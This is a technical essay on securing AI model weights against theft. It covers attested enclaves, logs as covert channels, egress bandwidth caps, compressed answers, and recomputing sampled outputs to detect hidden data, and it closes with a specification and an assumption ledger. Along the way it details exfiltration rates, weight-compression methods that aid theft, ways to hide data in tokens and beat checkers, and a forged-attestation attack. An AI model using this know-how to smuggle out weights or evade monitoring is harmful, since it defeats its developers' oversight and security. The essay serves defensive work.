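Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for a customer's phone. Apple left out remote shells, tools for inspecting a running system, and general-purpose logging. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a machine. Customers' devices send data only to machines that can prove they are running publicly listed software. Apple designed these rules to protect customers' data from its own staff, but they would suit weights equally well, because leaving out the shell prevents administrators from misusing it, whatever data the machine holds.

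An enclave may have a debug mode that lets engineers inspect its memory. The attestation document must show whether this mode is on, and the key service must withhold the weights' key if it is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the enclave too. The key service must also stop releasing the key to old versions of the program. Otherwise, an attacker could start a retired version with a known logging bug, which would still pass the service's checks and receive the key.

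The simplest rule for crash dumps is to forbid them on machines that hold real weights. Engineers can replay the same prompt and seed on a test machine with dummy weights, though this won't reproduce faults that depend on the real weights or on a broken chip. If the owner needs dumps for those cases, the server can encrypt them as follows:

1. The crashed machine encrypts the dump with a new random key.
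2. It encrypts that key with a public key built into its attested software, and erases the original.
3. Two employees carry the dump to a room with no network connection, where the matching private key is stored.

If the public key that encrypts crash dumps were in an ordinary settings file, an intruder could replace it with their own, crash the machine and collect a readable copy of the weights. Even a correctly encrypted dump should stay in the building, because a thief could keep it until the private key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. The server should encrypt its swap space with a key that it loses on shutdown, or run without swap.

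### The log as an observer

Whoever can read a log is an observer and needs a release policy of their own. Let R_log be the fields that the policy permits and V_log everything that the log's readers see, including dumps and measurements. The condition from the release policy then applies again:

if R_log(w, x, r) = R_log(w′, x, r), then V_log(w, x, r, s) = V_log(w′, x, r, s).

Here s includes any crash that a client can provoke. The log may record that the crash happened, but the crash must not add any information about the weights to it beyond the permitted fields.

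To limit how much an intruder could send out through the log, the owner needs to count the log's possible values. Suppose the example server writes one record for each of its 250 million requests a day. If each record may contain 4,000 bytes of free text, the log can carry 1 TB a day, enough for the whole model. A fixed record of 32 bytes reduces this to 8 GB a day.

The limit falls further if the gate writes the log, because the inference stack then controls only part of each record. The gate fills in the request number, the account and the arrival time. The stack can influence three other fields:

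- the length of the answer, rounded up to the next hundred tokens: 1,000 values, or about 10 bits;
- a status code from a list of 16: 4 bits;
- the response time, sorted into 16 ranges: 4 bits.

This makes 18 bits per request, so the daily capacity is

250,000,000 × 18 bits = 4.5 billion bits ≈ 0.56 GB.

The gate has to write exactly one record per request and sort the records by request number, because extra records or a meaningful order would let the log carry more information. If the operators need only totals, the server can instead publish 200 four-byte counters every minute, which comes to 1.15 MB a day.

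| Log format | Capacity per day | Time to carry 1 TB of weights | Time to carry 4 GB of adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 bytes of free text per request | 1 TB | 1 day | 6 minutes |
| 32-byte record | 8 GB | 4 months | 12 hours |
| 18 bits controlled by the stack | 0.56 GB | 5 years | 7 days |
| 200 counters a minute | 1.15 MB | 2,400 years | 9.5 years |

None of these formats protects a 256-bit key, because the key fits into eight counters or 15 of the 18-bit records, so it should be kept in a separate device. Any limit on total egress has to cover the log's capacity as well as that of the answers.

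### Records for investigators

Security teams need more detail than a few counters provide. The US State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion through a log of every access to its mailboxes, a feature Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. Few other victims had this log, and Microsoft couldn't supply it retroactively because it hadn't collected the data. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies log every access to signing keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires, or ten years for some valuable types.

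Guo and Tomlinson go further and advise logging customers' queries and the model's responses, as a first step towards detecting distillation. But such a log is itself excellent material for distillation. One day's log would contain about 15 times the number of tokens estimated earlier for the February 2026 campaigns against Anthropic.

The conflict is smaller for the records the Board wants, because they show who used a key, when and from where, but not the key itself. A weight server can log every decryption of its weights in the same detail without revealing any weights. If its machines start 1,000 times a day and each start adds a kilobyte to the log, the log grows by only 1 MB a day.

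Prompts and answers need stricter treatment. The owner can store them inside the protected environment, run the distillation detector there, and release only an account number and an alert code. Investigators who need the text can read it on an isolated machine after two people approve. This will slow investigations, which can take days even without such controls. The State Department needed about four days to confirm the intrusion with its log at hand. The delay still seems worth accepting, because otherwise everyone who can read the logs would have ideal data for distilling the model.

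Some owners will also want an emergency mode that records more. It has to appear in the release policy, with its own fields and limits, because an intruder could otherwise fake an emergency to switch it on.

### Searching for planted values

A proof about the inference program doesn't cover a monitoring tool that someone installs later, so the owner also needs a test. LeftoverLocals describes a simple one. One program filled local memory with a recognisable value, such as 123, so that the testers could tell leaked data from other data, and a second program read the memory and looked for that value. On Arm's GPUs the second program found nonzero data but never the planted value, and Arm concluded that the data did not come from a leak.

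For a weight server, the test could go as follows:

1. Build dummy models with the real architecture. In the first, set every weight to a distinctive number such as 39/256, which two-byte formats store exactly and PyTorch prints as 0.1523. Even a short error message will then reveal a leak. In the second, put a different 32-byte tag in every 4 KB of the file, so that a match shows which part leaked.

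2. Make a third model to catch leaked activations. Give one token's embedding a recognisable pattern and set the weights of the layers above it to zero. Most language models add each layer's result to its input, so the pattern will travel through the model unchanged.

3. Load each model through the normal release process and provoke every kind of failure: kill the program, exhaust its memory, send malformed prompts, cut the power and reset a GPU. Turn on every profiler and try to start the enclave in debug mode. The key service should refuse.

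4. Search every sink, meaning every place where data can end up. This includes disks and their free space, swap files, log servers, monitoring services, backups, support tickets, the management controllers' storage and recorded network traffic. Run a program on each GPU after the model stops and read whatever memory it can reach.

5. Look for the values in every likely form, including raw bytes, decimal text, lower-precision copies and compressed files. Decrypt encrypted sinks first, because the search will find nothing in them otherwise.

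6. Check the search itself by deliberately writing a planted value into each sink. Microsoft's investigation revealed limitations in its credential scanners, and a scanner that can't find a known value says little by finding nothing.

7. Fail the server if a planted value turns up anywhere that the policy doesn't permit, and repeat the test after every change to the software, drivers or monitoring tools.

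The search can miss values that a program has transformed unexpectedly. To catch some of these, the testers can run two dummy models that have different weights but give the same answers, using the same prompts and seeds for both, and compare the logs. They then need to investigate any difference that the permitted fields don't explain.

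## Capping how much data can leave

A search for planted values, like a proof, rules out only the failures that someone thought to look for. Suppose every safeguard so far has failed and an intruder controls all the machines that hold the weights. The intruder still has to get the data out of the building, through connections whose capacity the owner can limit. With an egress limit in place, a theft takes

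T = S / (f × L),

where S is the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, L is the number of bytes that may leave per day, and f is the share of those bytes that the thief can use. The defence works if T is longer than the time the owner needs to notice the theft and cut the connection.

### Large weights, small answers

Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The weights are slow to move because they are so large, and a simple device can count the bytes sent over a cable even if the computers behind it have been compromised.

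Greenblatt hoped that capping a model's output could do more than delay the theft of its weights, because a cap on lifetime output could be smaller than the model. A common rule was to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, and he argued that a company expecting its best model to generate far more tokens than it was trained on would do better to train a larger one. The larger model might then generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters. In his example, a future model writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The books take up 10 TB if they compress to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, which is a tenth of the model's assumed size.

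The example server is much busier for its size, generating 500 billion tokens, one for each parameter, every two days. In a later comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt called the strategy somewhat less compelling because companies were moving towards smaller models, although the hidden reasoning that these models produce usually doesn't have to leave. A busy public service therefore can't realistically cap the lifetime total below the size of its model, but it can cap the daily rate. Greenblatt originally estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break physical security, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees.

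In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had implemented "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures accompanying its model Claude Opus 4. Unusual bandwidth use can cause the suspicious traffic to be blocked. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the limits.

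### The uncompressed case

The example server sends out 1 TB of text a day, so without compression its daily cap can't be lower than that. An intruder who could fill the connection with any bytes could take the 1 TB of weights in one day. If the output gate accepts only token numbers, which can carry up to 17.6 bits each, the theft takes about 450 billion tokens, or 1.8 days of output. At $25 per million tokens, an accomplice posing as a customer would pay about $11 million for them. One public estimate of 57 billion tokens is eight times too low because it divides the size of the weights in bytes, not bits, by 17.6.

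These times assume that f = 1, meaning the intruder replaces every customer's answer with stolen data. A service that produced only gibberish for a day would attract attention, so an intruder who wants to stay hidden has to replace a smaller share of the answers.

### Compressing the answers

The owner can lower the cap by compressing the answers before they reach it. Greenblatt's design splits the service between an inner site, which holds the weights, and an outer site, which talks to customers:

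1. The outer site sends the prompt and a seed to the inner site.
2. The inner site computes the answer with the strong model and compresses it with a weaker one.
3. The compressed answer crosses the capped link.
4. The outer site, which has its own copy of the weaker model, restores the text and sends it to the customer.

The owner must be able to accept losing the weaker model. The method, arithmetic coding, uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the weaker model gives probability p. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 take 0.2, 1 and 6.6 bits, or 7.8 bits in total, compared with 53 bits for three arbitrary token numbers. The owner doesn't have to trust the compressor, because the cap applies to the bits that come out of it. An intruder who tampers with the compressor still can't send out more bits than the cap allows.

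*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from compression on real chatbot conversations. A public model with 7 billion parameters reduced the token numbers to 18% of their original size. Topic-specific adapters reduced them to 9%, or 10% when software had to choose the adapter from the prompt alone. An accompanying post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), applies these results to a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB of text a day. The minimum time to steal the weights rises from one day to five with the public model alone, and to ten with the adapters.

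That example is slightly pessimistic, because the percentages refer to token numbers, which take up about half as much space as the text. On the example server, compressed answers would come to about 55 GB a day. A cap of 100 GB a day would leave room for busy periods, and a thief would still need ten days to take the full 1 TB.

Both sites must calculate exactly the same probabilities. If a rounding difference changes a probability, the outer site may decode the wrong token, and the rest of the answer can turn to nonsense.

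Larger savings change what the customer receives. When the model rewrote its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, they compressed to between 3.4 and 3.9% of the original size. A more radical scheme sends only ten bits per answer. A small model outside the capped link drafts a solution and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, which the large model answers. The questions never cross the link, because the inner site can also run the small model and generate the same questions.

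Rinberg and colleagues tried this with two Anthropic models on problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one had solved. The small model corrected 23 to 72% of its answers on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. But the large model could see the correct solution when it replied, which it couldn't in a real service. On algebra problems, the small model did just as well when it answered its own questions. According to the post, the scheme would stretch the theft of 1 TB to 250 days if it worked every time, but it isn't ready for production.

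### Compressing the weights

Thieves can compress weights further than companies usually do. Companies usually need the compressed model to run quickly, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much weights can be compressed this way. They replaced groups of weights with the closest entries in a small table, then briefly retrained the restored model.

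A model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, scored 54.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The compression involved retraining the model on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. The compression is about 14-fold (16/1.15), although the paper calls it 16-fold. The model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, although the paper says performance didn't suffer.

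The results for larger models are less certain. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, though it had much less retraining. The paper's claim of 100-fold compression or more depends on a 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights changed surprisingly little at 0.1 bits each. Nobody fully evaluated that compressed model, and a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model still works.

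At 1.15 bits per weight, the example server's model would take up 72 GB, and it seems prudent to assume that a thief could get useful weights at this size. At 0.1 bits per weight, the model would take up 6 GB, and it seems prudent for testers to investigate whether the weights could still be useful.

Brown and colleagues also model the theft of a 3.6 TB model through 200,000 fake accounts, with a tenth of the output carrying stolen data. By their figures, if the accounts receive only text, the theft takes 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days uncompressed and under four days compressed. Images, speech and video need so much bandwidth that an owner should generate them on separate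 machines and reserve the tightest cap for the language model.

The paper tests some ways to make stolen weights less useful. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another method regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The paper reports that a thief could undo much of this for a single layer, but that reassembling a whole model looked much harder. Hidden marks in the weights survived ordinary retraining and could show where and when a copy was stolen, but the paper didn't test whether a thief could remove them deliberately.

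### Bursts, sites and small secrets

Traffic varies during the day, so a strict limit for every second would slow the service at busy times. A common solution is an allowance that refills at a steady rate r and can build up to a maximum b. In any period of length t, the data sent is then at most

b + r × t.

With b = 20 GB and r = 100 GB a day, a thief needs 9.8 days to take 1 TB. But the thief could take the 4 GB of adapters as fast as the cable can carry them, because they fit within the saved allowance. The maximum b should therefore be much smaller than any secret the cap is meant to protect.

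This rule is simple enough that a limiter can be proved to enforce it. The limiter should need fewer than 200 lines of code, according to an author reply on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. Greenblatt suggests splitting the optical fibre and attaching several independent meters, some made by entirely different manufacturing processes in case one supplier's hardware contains a back door. A cable with a physical limit on its data rate adds protection if all the meters fail. The total counted against the cap has to include logs, tool calls and maintenance traffic, since an intruder will use whichever route has spare capacity.

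Large services run the same model at many sites, so the specification should state the sum of the caps over all sites that hold the same weights. If ten sites each have a cap of 100 GB a day, an intruder who controls all of them can take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the full 1 TB in a day. If the ten sites instead split the example server's traffic and each have a cap of 10 GB a day, the same intruder needs ten days, and one who controls a single site needs 100 days.

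A cap on outgoing data does little to protect small secrets. In the post's example, a system sends out 1 GB a day, and a thief could take a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours, or in a day if the owner compresses the answers. A 32-byte key could leave at once under any workable cap. A cap also doesn't stop someone from training a student model to imitate the original, because the student learns from the same answers the cap is meant to let through.

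| Secret on the example server | At 1 TB a day | At 100 GB a day | At 2.75 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days | 1 year |
| Four-bit copy, 250 GB | 6 hours | 2.5 days | 3 months |
| Copy at 1.15 bits per weight, 72 GB | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 26 days |
| Adapters, 4 GB | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 35 hours |

The last column shows what might be possible if the owner also checks the answers.

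### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An intruder can hide stolen data in answers that look ordinary. In their paper on verifying inference, Rinberg and colleagues propose recomputing a random sample of answers on a trusted machine, with the same seeds, and looking for tokens that an uncompromised server would almost never have produced. This is faster than generating the answers, because the machine already has every token and can process them in one parallel pass.

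The paper defines security as a game:

1. An attacker inside the server and an accomplice outside agree on a method in advance.
2. The game draws n random bits, which stand for the weights, and a seed.
3. The inside attacker sees both and writes an answer of up to ℓ tokens.
4. The checker examines the answer. If it raises an alarm, the attackers lose.
5. The accomplice reads the answer and tries to state all n bits.

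A good checker keeps the attackers' chance of winning close to 1 in 2ⁿ, the chance of a blind guess succeeding, and rarely flags an honest answer.

The checker estimates how likely an honest server is to produce the answer with the same seed, allowing for rounding differences. It passes an answer of ℓ tokens if this probability is at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold in bits per token. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) of them can pass. By the log₂ N bound, an answer that passes carries at most ℓτ bits of hidden data. With τ = 0.1, an answer of 1,000 tokens carries at most 100 bits, and a thief would need at least 80 billion such answers to take 1 TB.

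This theorem holds even if the accomplice knows the seed. It also gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate, but at any useful threshold that limit is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative, so the owner has to measure the rate instead.

Two further theorems cover the case where the accomplice doesn't know the seed. In both, rounding leaves q acceptable tokens at a fraction p of positions and only one everywhere else. The researchers suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on their experiments. If the inside attacker has time to try only a limited number of alternatives, hidden data can't exceed (p + δ) log₂ q bits per token, for any small margin δ. With the suggested values, this limit is slightly more than 0.02 bits per token.

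The strongest set of assumptions adds a trusted component that supplies the random number for each token only after the attacker has committed to the previous one. This should lower the limit, but the printed formula gives 0.86 bits for the same p and q. The formula seems to treat every token forced on the attacker as wrong, although it would match the attacker's choice half the time by chance. Correcting for this gives about 0.0003 bits. Both theorems depend on p staying at 0.02, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker might find prompts that leave more positions open.

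### What the tests found

The researchers tested the checker on four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. They counted the tokens that the checker would accept at each position instead of simulating a particular attack. The logarithm of each count is the most data that any attack on those prompts could hide at that position. For the largest model, hidden data could use less than 0.5% of the tokens' capacity, so a theft would take over 200 times as long. Accuracy fell slightly with longer prompts.

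On the example server, 0.5% of 0.55 TB is 2.75 GB a day, the rate in the table's last column. The 100 GB cap limits an intruder who doesn't care about being caught, while the lower rate applies to one who wants to avoid setting off the alarm, so the two limits don't multiply.

The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in its abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in its list of contributions. The plots show the rate in percent, so 0.01% is almost certainly right and the abstract is missing a percent sign. At 0.01% per token, about one in ten honest answers of 1,000 tokens would still contain a false positive, so an alarm has to depend on many tokens together. The paper leaves the owner to decide whether to add up the evidence by customer, by machine or over time.

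The checker needs only a small sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The checking machine runs its code correctly and can't leak the weights itself. It can be slow and isolated, and needs to send out little more than its verdicts.
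- A tamper-proof log records every prompt, answer and seed.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which answers the machine will check.
- The intruder can't choose the seeds. The main text allows outside customers to choose them, but the appendix forbids it, and a specification should follow the appendix.
- No side channels exist, and every message that leaves is the answer to a recorded prompt.

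The output gate is a natural place to write the log, since every answer passes through it. The tests covered only ordinary generation, one token at a time. Some versions of speculative decoding accept any token a smaller model proposes if it is likely enough, which would give an intruder more choice of tokens.

The scheme does not detect leaks that come from the model running as intended. If a prompt injection caused the model to leak a weights file, the checking machine would reproduce the same output and find nothing wrong. The cap would still limit how fast the data could leave.

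### Exact recomputation

The remaining 0.5% exists mainly because the checker has to tolerate the rounding differences that arise when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order. If the computer keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010.

Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that this order is usually predictable. Repeated runs of unmodified serving software gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same type of GPU, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs, and number of requests processed together. The content of the other requests made no difference. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models that let parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order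 they finish.

Of these conditions, only the number of simultaneous requests normally changes while the server runs, so the log needs just one more number per step. With that number, a checker can pass or fail the answer based on an exact match. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, so the checking machine doesn't need the same hardware. He tested it on a model with 4 billion parameters.

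The alternative is to make the server add numbers in the same order however many requests it handles. This slows the server, but estimates of the slowdown vary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version reduced throughput by about 61.5% and a later one by about 34%, while Cankaya estimates the loss at around 20%.

Exact matching leaves at least one gap if the inference stack chooses the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. An intruder could try different batch sizes until rounding produced a token they wanted, and then truthfully report the size used. A component outside the stack should therefore set the batch size as well as the seed.

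*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies the same principle to agreements between parties that don't trust each other's hardware. All traffic passes through a device that records a cryptographic commitment to it, so nobody can change the record later. An inspector then picks outputs at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation predicts them well. A better prediction leaves less room for hidden data. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed could supply such records, since it fingerprints everything that enters or leaves a data centre. This proposal is also still only a design.

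### Time to respond

Detecting a theft protects the weights only once someone acts on it. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before people can react, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model is obsolete before the thief has all of it. An egress limit is meant to make the fastest thefts take days, and checking the answers is meant to stretch that to months or years.

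The US State Department needed about four days to confirm the Storm-0558 intrusion, even with a good log. In four days, an intruder could take 400 GB through a cap of 100 GB a day. That is less than the full 1 TB, but enough for both the four-bit copy and the 72 GB copy. Protecting the 72 GB copy for four days would require a cap of 18 GB a day, and the example server's compressed answers alone need 55 GB a day. Very brief answers would reduce the traffic to about 20 GB a day, if customers accepted them.

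Responding faster is probably easier. At 100 GB a day, the owner has 17 hours before the 72 GB copy is complete. An automatic rule could cut the allowance to 10 GB a day as soon as several checks fail, which would slow the service but give investigators about a week. This cut should not require a person's approval. The owner can use unannounced drills to measure the time from the first altered answer to the closing of the connection.

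## A worked specification and how to judge a claim to meet it

The owner still has to combine the gate, release policy, cap and tests in one document that an outsider can check. For the example server, the document first lists the secrets: the weights, every copy or adapter made from them, the decryption keys, and, until the gate releases it, every value the server computes from any of these.

The specification next lists the observers: clients, operators of outside tools, network watchers, the cloud operator, administrators and log readers. Any observers who might collude count as one. The list omits co-tenants because the server runs on its own machines.

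Each observer o has a list of declared releases, Rₒ, and a view, Vₒ, which is everything o sees. Clients get the fields chosen in the release policy, log readers get the short records the gate writes, and network watchers get the sizes and times of messages. As before, w stands for the weights, x for the prompts, r for the seeds and s for everything else a client can influence.

### The seven clauses

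1. Release. For every observer o and all w, w′, x, r and s:

   if Rₒ(w, x, r) = Rₒ(w′, x, r), then Vₒ(w, x, r, s) = Vₒ(w′, x, r, s).

If two sets of weights give an observer the same declared releases, that observer must see the same run. The observer's view includes the time each message leaves, rounded up to a whole second.

2. Gate. For every sequence of actions α:

   D(α) = D(purge(α)), and every message that the gate forwards belongs to M.

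D is what the machines outside the gate see, purge deletes whatever the inference machines did after the gate last acted, and M is the set of permitted messages. The inference machines can therefore affect the outside only through the gate.

3. Seed. For the token at position t of request n:

   yₜ = S(f(w, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), rₜ), where rₜ = F(K, n, t).

Every token is the one that the model f and the sampler S produce from the given seed. A separate device computes the seed with a pseudorandom function F and a secret key K. Reporting an error doesn't produce a new seed, and the inference machines don't choose the batch size.

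4. Budget. For every account, at every moment, including during a crash or restart:

   tokens sent this month ≤ saved count ≤ 10 million.

5. Egress. Whatever the machines behind the gate do, in any period of t days:

   data sent ≤ 1 GB + 100 GB × t.

   All sites that hold the same weights share this allowance, and logs and tool calls count towards it.

6. Key. For every observer o and all keys k and k′:

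   Vₒ(k) ≈ Vₒ(k′).

   No efficient observer can tell which key encrypts the stored weights.

7. Copying. No attack tried before a stated date, with a stated number of tokens and accounts, recovers the final layer or trains a student model beyond the chosen pass marks.

Like all delimited release properties, Clause 1 no longer forbids anything once the answers determine the weights in principle. For clients, the specification therefore adds the simulation-based property, with a simulator that may send only the client's own prompts.

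The gate has to hold each answer until a time that depends only on the lengths of the prompt and the answer, because rounding the times in a formula doesn't stop a client from measuring the real ones. Suppose the schedule allows 30 seconds for a certain prompt and an answer of 1,000 tokens. If one model takes 18 seconds and another takes 25, the gate releases both answers after 30. If an answer isn't ready in time, the gate sends a fixed error code and records a violation. Because the gate holds the whole answer, customers can't watch it appear word by word.

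The numbers in different clauses must also be consistent. A group with 25,000 accounts could collect 250 billion tokens a month under clause 4. The earlier example of a copying requirement allowed only 20 billion, which the group could collect in about two and a half days. The owner should repeat the tests with more tokens or lower the budget.

### The evidence each clause can have

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) distinguishes between formal proofs under stated assumptions, reproducible observations within limits, probabilistic judgements and unresolved claims. The first three correspond to provable, testable and statistical clauses, respectively.

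| Clause | Kind of evidence | Component to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Release: content | Provable for the design, statistical for the running GPUs | The machine that recomputes a sample of answers |
| 1. Release: timing | Testable | The gate's clock and schedule |
| 2. Gate | Provable for the gate's program, testable for the cabling | The gate's hardware |
| 3. Seed | Provable for the seed device, statistical for the use of its seeds | The seed device and the recomputing machine |
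| 4. Budget | Provable | The gate's protected counter |
| 5. Egress | Provable | The limiter |
| 6. Key | Provable, if the encryption is sound | The key device |
| 7. Copying | Statistical | The test team and its choice of attacks |

The most important clause has some of the weakest evidence. A proof can show that the design determines every token, but nobody can yet prove that commercial GPUs follow the design. If the owner recomputes 1% of the answers, a single altered answer has a 99% chance of going undetected. That answer could contain the decryption key, so the key has to stay on its own device.

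Claims about timing could be proved, rather than only tested, on simpler hardware. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues formally specified and verified timing isolation for a processor design whose circuits they could inspect.

Some channels will remain, and the specification should state what it requires of them. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products, lists four possible requirements for covert channels: limit their capacity, eliminate some types and limit others, eliminate all of them, or monitor those above a certain capacity. The requirements that set a limit have a blank for the maximum capacity, so a specification that says only "covert channels are limited" is incomplete.

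### How evaluation schemes treat assumptions

Common Criteria (2022) treats assumptions as true during an evaluation, and they are "not tested in any way". To prevent abuse, it allows assumptions only about a product's surroundings, not the product itself. However, if a supplier provides no evidence about a component, that component becomes part of the surroundings, and the specification includes a statement that it must work as intended. This could happen to the GPU on a weight server. The certificate would be valid but would depend on an untested statement about the hardware that holds the weights.

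SESIP, a scheme for certifying the parts of connected devices, has a useful rule for products that combine certified parts. GlobalPlatform's *Why SESIP?* (2026), a white paper for the car industry, explains that each part's certificate lists conditions that its surroundings must meet. Whoever builds on the part must satisfy each condition or pass it on to the next builder. By default, the finished product can claim only the lowest assurance level among its parts.

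Suppose a processor is secure only if nobody attaches hardware to its memory. A hypervisor can't prevent that, so the hypervisor's maker passes the condition on to the data centre, which needs locks, guards and seals. A SESIP certificate may not cover such an attack, because the scheme's European standard, *EN 17927:2023*, requires the threat model to include only a remote attacker and makes physical access optional.

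### The assumption ledger

For each assumption, a ledger for the example server should record the evidence supporting it and how the owner would learn that it has failed.

| Assumption | Clauses | Evidence for it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of outgoing connections is complete | 2, 5 | Cable survey, search for planted values | A planted value or unexplained traffic outside the gate |
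| Nobody attaches hardware to the machines | 1, 2, 6 | Locked cages, two-person rule, inspections | A broken seal or an unexplained restart |
| The gate's and limiter's hardware match their models | 2, 4, 5 | Tests, independent meters from different suppliers | The meters disagree |
| The GPUs compute the correct tokens | 1, 3 | Recomputed sample of answers | More mismatches than in tests of an honest server |
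| Every answer is ready by its scheduled time | 1 | Load tests with the longest prompts | Error codes for late answers, especially in a few accounts |
| The seed key is random and secret | 3 | Evaluation of the seed device | Someone predicts a seed |
| No group controls more than 25,000 accounts | 7 | Identity checks, attempts by testers to open false accounts | Shared payment details or timing across more accounts |
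| No better extraction attack exists | 7 | Dated tests on open models | A new published attack |
| The smallest useful copy is 72 GB | 5 | Compression tests on the owner's model | A method that makes smaller copies useful |
| Staff can close the connection within 12 hours of the start of a theft | 5 | Unannounced drills | A drill takes longer |
| Nobody can read the weights from power use or radio emissions | 1 | Laboratory measurements, distance from the public | None, because listening leaves no trace |

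The 12-hour limit comes from clause 5. In that time, an intruder can send out at most 51 GB, which is less than the 72 GB copy. The last assumption deserves the most suspicion because nobody would notice if it failed. Under the scheme in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, that assumption would probably count as unresolved.

The second column shows which clauses could fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which discusses assurance cases for robots (structured arguments that connect a claim to its evidence and assumptions), warns against combining evidence without considering common causes of failure. Suppose clauses 1, 2 and 6 each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three happening together would be one in a million. But if the 1% is the chance that someone bribes a technician to attach a recorder,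 which would make all three clauses fail, the probability is close to one in a hundred.

The ledger also needs an expiry date. SESIP certificates last five years, but a weight server may get new software every week. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* treats any change to the model or the serving system as a new configuration. The owner should therefore change the gate as rarely as possible, to keep its proof valid, and retest everything else after each update.

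### "The hypervisor is formally verified, so the weights are safe"

AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine is a good case for this claim. Under its assumptions and for the operations it covers, the proof is strong evidence that co-tenants and the rest of the hypervisor can't read a virtual machine's private data. According to Murray and colleagues, even the highest levels of Common Criteria didn't require proofs about the code itself in 2013.

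It doesn't follow that the weights are safe. Murray and colleagues list three reasons why published security proofs fail: an error in the logic, unrealistic assumptions, or a property that is too weak or doesn't mean what people thought. Machine checking makes logical errors very unlikely, but the property in this claim is too weak because it doesn't restrict what the inference program itself sends out. The GPU and timing may also fall outside the proof. In the 2013 version of seL4, for example, a program could overrun its time slot by calling the kernel just before the slot ended, and the proof didn't cover the delay.

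Experience with cryptographic software also shows why it matters what a proof covers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by Cryspen, the maker of libcrux, acknowledges several bugs but says that none had been found in verified code by the time of writing. On either account, users of the libraries were exposed to bugs that the word "verified" might have led them to rule out.

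The next question is who the observer in the theorem is and what that observer may learn. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a PLDI tutorial description, states that the confidentiality result is relative to a definition of an observer. A good answer would include that definition, the permitted flows, the operations covered, and whether GPU memory counts as part of the virtual machine, rather than cite the length of the proof.

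### "The model runs in an attested enclave"

If the hardware is sound, this claim means that only the approved program received the weights and that the cloud operator's software can't read them. This is valuable, and Irregular notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for its two highest security levels.

But a fingerprint identifies a program without showing that it is safe. A program that returns every logit, or has a bug that prints its memory, can still pass attestation. The *SL5 Standard* also warns of composition attacks, which combine individually authorised operations to extract data, and says that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent them.

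The attestation may be false. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail, an attack that requires placing a small device between a memory chip and its slot and taking over the operating system's kernel. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and used such keys to bypass NVIDIA's GPU protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged document with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope.

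Against a key service that accepts any genuine chip, a thief who already has the encrypted weights could use the attack as follows:

1. The thief buys a suitable server and extracts its attestation key.
2. The thief signs a document that contains the approved program's fingerprint and the thief's own public key.
3. The key service accepts the document and sends the weights' key.
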